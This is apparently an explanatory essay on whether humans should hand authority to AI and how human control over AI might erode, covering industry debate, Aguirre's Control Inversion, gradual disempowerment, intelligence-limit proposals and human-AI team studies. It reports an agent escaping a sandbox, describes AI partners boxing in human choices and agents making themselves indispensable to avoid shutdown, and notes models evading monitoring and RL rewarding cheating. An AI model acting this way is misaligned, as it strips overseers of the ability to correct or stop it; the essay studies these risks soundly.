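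Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised similar objections without naming Anthropic. At the DealBook Summit in November, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also quotes him calling it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. On November 22, after Anthropic announced a mathematical breakthrough, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, also without naming the company.

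Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic on November 25. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She called this view common inside the company and reported that critics feared it would put society on a slippery slope to giving up free will.

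Mills collected earlier remarks by Amodei that seemed to support such a view:

- In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
- The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people.
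- In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

The report also included evidence on the other side. Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

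Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had "mixed" views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

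Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Anthropic's CEO as saying that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also said that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses, and might need to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself. He didn't say where that second limit should be. The answer matters a good deal because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's stock market filing.

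Amodei then accused unnamed AI chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with this criticism. Axios told *Newsweek* that it stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

Mills's report and Amodei's denial contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, and both can be true. Mills wrote mainly about employees' views on giving AI some decision-making power, while Amodei denied that he personally wanted people to surrender free will. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't give the number of employees who hold these views. She also combines the belief that a handover will happen with the belief that it should, although the employee Teslo met held only the first.

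Most of Amodei's earlier remarks are also compatible with his denial. Making a safety-critical decision can be a task, and he can predict that AI will direct researchers without recommending that it govern a country. An economy in which AI systems decide what to reward is harder to describe as a task, but he offered it as one possibility. The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address the earlier remarks.

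Later commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), calls Axios's framing uncharitable at best and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected handover.

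Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own position on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan. He argues that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to handover he knows of is worse or unstable.

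### Allocating hospital beds

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a driverless taxi, but many decisions involve both. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and three patients who need it. An AI predicts what would happen to each of them, and we assume for simplicity that its predictions are perfectly accurate.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years of life if they survive |
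|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 70% | 6 |
| Ben | 60% | 90% | 50 |
| Carla | 5% | 30% | 20 |

If the hospital wants to save as many lives as possible, it should give the bed to Ana, whose chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points. If it wants to save as many years of life as possible, it should choose Ben, who gains an average of 15 years, compared with 3 for Ana and 5 for Carla. If it gives priority to the sickest patient, Carla gets the bed.

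Predicting survival is a task, so the car argument applies to it. If the AI does it better than doctors, using the doctors' predictions will lead to more deaths. Choosing between the three rules is closer to governing because it decides whose interests come first, and better predictions can't show which rule is right. Amodei's distinction therefore supports having people choose the rule and AI apply it.

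That division is useful but hard to maintain, because no written rule covers every case. The hospital might not have considered whether to move a patient who is already in a bed, or whether it should matter that a patient's family lives hours away. An AI that settles thousands of such cases is gradually making policy. If the AI learned to allocate beds by imitating past decisions, nobody chose the rule, and the AI may be copying preferences that the hospital would be ashamed to write down.

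Scale matters too. A system that allocated every hospital bed in the country would be doing the same task as one that allocated beds in a single hospital, but it would have more influence over who lives than most elected officials do.

The hospital could respond by having doctors approve every allocation, but this gives them authority over the part of the decision that AI does better. They might save more lives by publishing the rule, checking a sample of the allocations, hearing complaints and changing the rule when they see results they can't defend. A doctor could still step in when she had information the system lacked. People would then have the final say over the policy, but not over every allocation.

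Some patients and families would object to this arrangement even if it saved more lives. They might want a person to hear their case and answer for the decision. Not having that person is a real loss, and people who value human authority for its own sake would weigh it against the lives saved.

### Which decisions, for how long, and with whose permission

Amodei, Altman and Wang all oppose handing society over to AI, and their companies all build systems that do more and more work by themselves. The practical disagreement is mostly about how many of the decisions between driving a car and running a country AI should take on, such as allocating hospital beds, sentencing criminals, awarding welfare payments and admitting students to schools. The principle that people should stay in control doesn't settle how much AI should decide in any of these cases.

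People are also more likely to agree on a transfer they can reverse. Someone who would never let AI govern permanently might let it allocate beds for two years. To keep the transfer reversible, the doctors in the earlier example might stay in practice by making one decision in ten themselves, which would cause about 40 more deaths a year if the AI works properly. Counting only deaths, this is worth doing only if the chance of a serious hidden fault is more than about 2%. As people became more confident in the AI, someone who cared only about saving lives would eventually let the doctors' skills lapse, while someone who cared about legitimacy might accept the extra deaths to keep the transfer reversible.

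Even if the hospital can later stop using the AI, it can't undo some of the AI's decisions, such as denying a bed to a patient who then dies. The same is true when doctors decide, so this is a reason to test the system carefully, but not to prefer people.

The sides are furthest apart on who could authorise a lasting transfer. Alexander would require that "we" are satisfied the AI is aligned, but doesn't specify whether "we" means its developers, a government or most of humanity. Amodei would rely on legitimate democratic processes, but he rejects giving government to AI, so he doesn't need to explain how a vote to do so would work. Voters couldn't consent for people in other countries or people not yet born. Making the AI's authority lapse unless each new parliament renewed it would avoid part of this problem. Christiano's long delay for reflection would let many more people take part, but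 someone would still have to decide when to end it.

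## The view that formal authority will not amount to real control

Some writers think people could keep every formal right to decide, veto and stop, and still lose the power to change what happens. They have made this argument about one person working with an AI partner, about superintelligent systems, and about whole societies. Their concern differs from the dispute over handover, which is about whether people should give up authority over AI.

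### The Queen's Dilemma

In the Queen's Dilemma, a thought experiment based on a variant of chess, one AI plays White against a person and a second AI, who play Black together. When the person rolls a six on a die, she may move the queen or pass. On any other roll, her AI partner moves, and it can move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between people and AI, since the AI partner acts about five times for every chance the person gets.

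Suppose she tells her partner to put winning above everything else. The partner is the better player, so her queen moves tend to lower Black's chance of winning. It can't take away her right to make any legal queen move when she rolls a six, but it can place the other pieces so that the queen has few squares available and none of them matters much. Players accept that a queen sometimes gets boxed in during ordinary play, but here the partner does it deliberately, to limit how much her moves can hurt Black's chances.

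Whether boxing in the queen helps Black depends on the gap in skill. As an invented example, suppose Black has 30 turns left, so she can expect to make five moves. Boxing in the queen lowers Black's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, because a trapped queen is less useful, but it prevents all the harm her moves would do.

| Loss from each of her moves | Loss over five moves | Net effect of boxing in the queen |
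|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | −3 points |
| 4 points | 20 points | +12 points |
| 6 points | 30 points | +22 points |

A partner that aims only to win leaves the queen free in the top row and restricts its movement in the other two. The person may play equally well in all three rows. Her loss per move is how much worse her move is than the one her partner would have made, so it grows as the partner improves.

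*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI whose goal is human welfare, since such an AI could make a veto less likely without harming anyone. The argument does not apply to systems that treat a veto as evidence that they may be wrong. This exception is important because a system unsure of its goal has a reason to keep people able to correct it.

### A partner that counts her wish to play

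The main reply is that the person gave her partner the wrong goal. If she cared only about winning and knew how much weaker she was, she could pass every time she rolled a six. A truly aligned partner would also take into account her wish to take part, and would accept a lower chance of winning so that she could.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle how much chance of winning the partner should give up. Suppose she values taking part as much as 15 points of winning chance. The partner now leaves the queen free in the middle row as well, because boxing it in would gain only 12 points. In the bottom row it would gain 22, so even this partner boxes the queen in. The more skilled the partner, the more winning chance it gives up by preserving her say, so whatever fixed value she puts on her say, a skilled enough partner will gain more than that by boxing the queen in. She could avoid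 this by refusing to trade her say for any amount of winning, but few people would hold to that if the game stood for something like a medical decision and winning meant saving lives.

If she understood the trade and would accept it, she has arguably lost nothing she wanted. But the number is hard to find, because people seldom know how much they would give up for a say in a decision, and their answer may change from case to case. A partner that guesses 5 when the truth is 15 will limit her choices too early, even though it is trying to do what she wants. It could ask her first, but then it would have to explain a plan that she may not be able to follow.

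She also has some bargaining power if the partner isn't aligned. She can threaten to make bad moves unless it leaves her with real choices. The partner must then either give her some say or trap the queen completely, which means playing almost without its most powerful piece against an opponent with a full set. But a partner that can win without the queen has little reason to bargain.

### Five requirements for meaningful control

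In his 2025 paper *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, makes the stronger claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most fields, would take power from people instead of giving it to them. He defines meaningful human control by five requirements, which can be illustrated with an AI that runs a country's electricity grid.

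- **Comprehensibility:** the operators can understand what the AI is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** they can change its aims, for instance by putting reliable supply to hospitals ahead of low prices.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits it won't cross, such as never cutting off a whole city.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can turn the AI off.

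The definition is demanding, because an AI that failed one requirement might still be under a good deal of human control. A legislature that can change its central bank's goals, for example, keeps considerable control even if it can't reverse an individual interest-rate decision. Losing the power to shut an AI down would be much worse than losing some understanding of it.

The power to shut down an AI system can also become useless while the switch still works. If the AI has run the power grid for ten years and nobody else can, turning it off means a blackout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. *Human Control* (2023) points out that even an agent that obeys every shutdown request can avoid receiving them by making itself indispensable.

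This problem has partial solutions. The grid company could keep a simpler backup system and practise switching to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, and adds that effective control doesn't require a person to approve every action. But the backup costs money every year and is never as good as the AI, so the company will be more tempted to stop paying for it as the AI builds up a good record.

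### Why Aguirre thinks superintelligence can't meet them

Aguirre argues that control is adversarial by nature because a system with a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. People who try to control it are then in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks they would lose, whatever constraints they started with. There is some evidence that AI systems get around constraints. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

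One escape doesn't show that people must lose every such contest. The more intelligent side can lose if the other side starts with nearly all the resources and sets the rules. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the immediate danger comes from how much critical infrastructure an AI controls, regardless of its intelligence. Even an AI that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical checkpoints, such as a required delay before anyone can transfer control of a power station. The paper acknowledges that these measures can't stop a system that gets around them and acts before anyone responds. Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest where people have already connected AI to the systems they would need to protect from it.

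Aguirre next argues that even if the AI were perfectly aligned, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would be so large that control would be impossible or meaningless. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. If an AI ran at 200 times human speed, an hour that its supervisor spent considering a proposal would be equivalent to 200 hours, or five working weeks, for the AI. Waiting for her answer would waste most of its ability, but if it carried on working, the situation she was considering would no longer exist by the time she answered.

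This is a good argument against supervising individual decisions, but she could still set the AI's goals and limits in advance and inspect the results later. Whether that counts as control depends on how well she can judge results she couldn't have produced. An aligned AI would try to explain the important choices in terms she could follow. But she would depend on it to decide which choices were important, and she could be sure it decided well only if she already knew it was aligned.

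Aguirre's remaining argument is about the conditions under which companies build AI. Companies are racing one another and save money by delegating more to AI, and AI systems might spread without permission. Even if adequate controls were possible, companies might not install them. This argument is about what people will choose under pressure, so it can't show that control is unattainable. An enforceable agreement between governments could in principle change those choices.

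Import AI, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic, described *Control Inversion* as gesturing at some of the hardest parts of AI safety. That seems fair. Together, the arguments give good reasons to expect control to get harder as the gap widens, but they don't establish that control is impossible.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People who think control has fundamental limits often cite a result that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. A regulator tries to keep an outcome steady while something else disturbs it. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. However well the regulator chooses, then,

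number of possible outcomes ≥ D / R

If an AI can run the grid in 12 different ways and the operators have three possible instructions, they can't narrow the results to fewer than four. To guarantee a single result, they would need 12 instructions. Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to imply that a supervisor who can only approve or reject plans would have little control over an AI with millions of options.

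The law proves less than this about intelligence, because variety is not the same as capability. A chess engine has the same legal moves as a beginner and wins by choosing better among them. The law's measure of variety also includes differences that people may not care about. If 10 of the 12 ways of running the grid give the same reliability at the same price, the operators can treat them as one.

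An emergency stop avoids the limit set by Ashby's law. The law assumes that one response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances, but a working off-switch turns the AI off regardless of what it was about to do. The law therefore gives more reason to think people will struggle to steer a complex system in detail than to think they will be unable to stop it. Operators can also increase their own variety by using other AI systems to monitor the first, though they then have to control those systems too.

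### Institutions that no longer need people

The person in the chess example could bargain only while her partner needed the queen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, saying that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover, hostile AI or single transformative advance.

Institutions serve people partly because people have formal rights, such as votes and property, and partly because institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, as Ball also argues. Even a government that ignores the opposition's votes has to worry about a general strike. If AI does the work, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, even though people will still have their formal rights.

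For example, suppose a government gets 65% of its revenue from taxes on workers' wages and spending. If all the workers went on strike, it would lose most of its revenue. Now suppose AI companies grow until workers provide only 5% of the revenue and the companies provide nearly all the rest. The same strike would be just as legal, but the government would lose only that 5%. It would also have a new reason to listen to the AI companies, because it would depend on them for most of its revenue.

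A loss of human control in one institution can then lead to losses in others. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can spend some of it on lobbying for rules that favour AI. A government that relies on taxing those companies has little reason to refuse. If AI also writes most of what people read, it may affect whether they see this as a problem. People can lose control this way through a series of reasonable decisions, without anyone having to vote to hand over power.

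### How strong is each step?

The argument begins with AI replacing most human labour. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on this happening across much of the economy, because workers who still hold essential jobs can strike. The economists who expect people to stay in demand would dispute this step, although some of them also expect workers' share of income to fall close to zero. Workers with a tiny share of a very rich economy could live well but have little bargaining power.

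The claim that institutions stop serving people they don't need is less certain. Retired people do hardly any paid work, yet many democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions. Pensioners vote, and younger people support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The example of pensions shows that formal rights can protect people who provide no labour. But pensioners live among workers who sympathise with them, and there has never been a country where almost nobody's work was needed.

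Countries with a lot of oil are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most people. Some are harsh dictatorships, while Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A few countries with very different histories can't settle the question, but they suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its people economically, if those institutions are in place beforehand.

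It is also unclear how much control people have to lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI gains power from whether people lose it. He also notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democratic public losing it. Billions of people have little influence over their governments today, so a loss of human influence would change less for them than for others. It could still leave everyone worse off, since people who live under a dictator now can at least hope that the army will one day refuse his orders.

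*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. It finds this assumption in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that mass unemployment could plausibly interrupt progress. Customers without wages buy less, which reduces the money available for data centres, and angry voters may restrict AI while they still can. This possibility makes a smooth decline in human control less likely, but people wouldn't necessarily end up with more control, since a government facing unrest might use AI to suppress it.

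*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the scenario as a chain from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Welfare payments could break that chain, but they wouldn't address the main worry of Kulveit and colleagues, because people who live on payments from a government that doesn't need them have no way except voting to insist that the payments continue.

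Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data, international coordination, regulation and new ways to strengthen human influence. Their argument is best read as a warning that votes and property rights would have to preserve the human influence that labour now also helps to secure. Whether they could is an open question, and nobody can test it until people have to rely on them.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

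If control gets harder as AI moves further ahead of people, one answer is to keep the gap between them small. In their November 30 statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to do this. Their reason, which resembles Aguirre's second argument, is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

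The proposal would limit how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people and require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply or what would happen if they didn't. Stephen Downes, a commentator on learning technology, concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh for a proposal presented as a starting point, but a limit that can always be raised restrains companies only if someone else can refuse to raise it.

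A limit on intelligence would also address some of the arguments above much better than others. It would keep the partner in the Queen's Dilemma from getting so good that giving her a say would hurt their results too much. It would do less about speed, because a company could run a million copies of a model that was no more intelligent than its best engineers. It would hardly affect gradual disempowerment, which requires only that AI can do most people's jobs, and a limit set above human ability would permit that.

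### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Any such limit needs a measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so how well it predicts is the best single sign of progress.

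A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

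The test has to use text that the model didn't see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses its internal source code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. The table gives the loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are conversions of these figures, assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token.

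| | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The first ChatGPT scores 37%, and a model that makes mathematical discoveries scores 47%. Small changes in the score can therefore mean very large changes in what a model can do, and the score doesn't show in advance what those changes will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what the proposal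 is meant to limit.

Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but sees two obvious problems. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. He notes that GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own graph, though it came out almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including the first models that reason at length before they answer.

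### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to using it as a limit.

He also thinks loss misses too much about a model's capability, and he cites scores from a broad capability index, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

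Kaplan next objects that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice. By changing how they train a model, they could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. An outside inspector would have to understand the training in detail to notice.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and it has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If a task accidentally rewards cheating, for instance, the model learns to cheat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

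The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are a strong objection to limits based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan's disagreement with him is therefore narrower than it looks. Kaplan would keep loss and also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people need to know to keep control, but they are harder to measure, especially if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

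Limiting computing power, another common proposal, has a similar weakness. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that were the most capable of their time.

Dario Amodei has proposed limiting speed as well as capability. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Two weeks is very little time to study a system that may work hundreds of times faster than the people studying it. But a company can follow this rule without first agreeing with its rivals on how to measure intelligence,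 as a perplexity limit would require.

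## Does a person improve a team whose AI is the stronger partner?

Gwern expects people to drop out of each kind of work once they stop improving what the AI does, while Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to keep up. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by choosing a task at which the AI is better than the person and measuring whether the team does better with or without her.

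### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person can overrule it. She corrects 40 of its 100 errors but replaces 60 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones. The team is right in 880 cases, or 88%, compared with 90% for the AI alone, even though she corrected 40% of the errors and replaced less than 7% of the right answers.

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

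team accuracy = (1 − e) + ce − s(1 − e)

The team beats the AI if ce is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently if

c / s > (1 − e) / e

If the AI's error rate is 10%, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve on the AI's accuracy. In the example, she is only six times as likely. The table keeps her judgement the same and changes only the AI.

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Team |
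|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 53 | 82.7% |
| 90% | 40 | 60 | 88.0% |
| 95% | 20 | 63 | 90.7% |
| 99% | 4 | 66 | 92.8% |

If the person's judgement stayed the same whichever AI she worked with, she would improve the results of any AI that is right less than about 86% of the time and worsen the results of any that is right more often. In practice, her judgement would probably change. A better AI's remaining errors may be harder to spot, but she may also learn to overrule it less often.

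The condition assumes that all errors are equally bad. If her 40 corrections each catch a cancer that the AI missed, and her 60 mistakes each lead to an unnecessary biopsy, patients may be better off with the less accurate team.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as an effect size called Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

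| Comparison | Effect size (g) | Difference on that test |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 6.4 points better |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | 2.3 points worse |
| Team against the better partner, when that is the person | +0.46 | 4.6 points better |
| Team against the better partner, when that is the AI | −0.54 | 5.4 points worse |

Teams tended to beat their better partner when that partner was the human, but not when it was the AI. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and the team scored 69%, below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, though they didn't test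 this explanation directly.

The results varied widely. Teams did worse than the better partner working alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better when it was to create something, such as text or an image (g = +0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is mostly evidence about teams in which a person can overrule the AI. Only three experiments divided the work between the partners in advance, and although their average effect was positive, that is too few to rely on.

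The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used systems much weaker than today's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that many of these systems were simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not apply to work with current models. Newer AI can discuss its reasoning, which might help people judge it. But it is also the stronger partner in more tasks, and teams in the experiments did worst when the AI was the stronger partner.

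The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teams that received this feedback did somewhat better. In experiments where the AI gave explanations, teams got better results than either partner alone when people also received feedback, and worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. Still, someone who never learns when the AI was wrong will plausibly be bad at predicting when it will be wrong again.

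### Seven studies of clinicians

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of the override condition for decisions with two possible answers. If the AI is the more accurate partner and the team keeps every answer the person and the AI agree on, the team is more accurate than the AI exactly when its overrides are right more often than wrong.

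They then examined seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and gave a final decision. Overruling the AI therefore usually meant keeping their first answer. The last two columns show how often clinicians overruled the AI when only the clinician or only the AI was right.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a right answer against the AI | Kept a wrong answer against the AI |
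|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The team beat both partners only in the last three rows, where the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. Wherever the AI was better, the team did better than the clinicians but worse than the AI.

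Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts show that in the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by listening to it too little. Clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% of the time or more, but those who were wrong when the AI was right still kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time. In the colorectal study, clinicians gave up more of their right answers but kept only 23% of their wrong ones, and the team gained accuracy.

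Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used real systems, for colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, were both successes, so the table doesn't show how clinicians treat a real AI that is better than they are. People can also trust an AI too much. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

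### Shared errors and shared information

A person can't correct an AI's errors if she would have made them herself, however good her judgement. Suppose again that the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and that she would be wrong in 300, with two possible answers in each case. If their errors are unrelated, she is right in 70 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. If the same cases are difficult for both, she might be right in only 10.

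She must also find the cases where she is right among their disagreements. She is right in 70 of 340 disagreements if their errors are unrelated, and in 10 of 220 if their errors are heavily shared. Without other evidence of who is right, such as how confident each of them is, she should always defer to the AI.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a threshold for the correlation between the partners' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both partners fail in exactly the same cases. Above the threshold, no rule that combines the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. The partners then disagree mostly when both are unsure, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

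In an example from Guo and colleagues, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time trained at the same hospital and learned the same rules of thumb. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining their answers probably won't help, but at 0.4 it can. The threshold, the highest correlation at which combining answers still helps, falls as the number of possible answers rises, to about a third of its original level with ten answers. When Guo and colleagues tested their theory on image-classification data, predicted and actual team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. But their simple formula for the threshold is exact only for equally good partners who are barely better than guessing, so a hospital can't use it to work out how correlated the errors of a strong AI and a weaker doctor can be before combining their answers stops helping.

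*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from the information that the person and the AI each use to reach an answer. Two independent pieces of evidence can be worth far more than one. In the paper's example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one raises the alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, using independent evidence, it is 83%.

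If both relied on the same X-ray, however, their agreement means much less. People tend to overlook this and count the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and work out when a person who makes this mistake still benefits the team. The table applies their formulas to a case where the person's own evidence is worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand.

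| Overlap | The team is best when the AI has |
|---|---|
| 25% | Up to 2.6 times as much information as the person |
| 50% | Up to 1.4 times as much |
| 60% | Between 0.4 and 1.2 times as much |
| 70% | Between 0.8 and 1.06 times as much |
| 75% or more | The team is never best |

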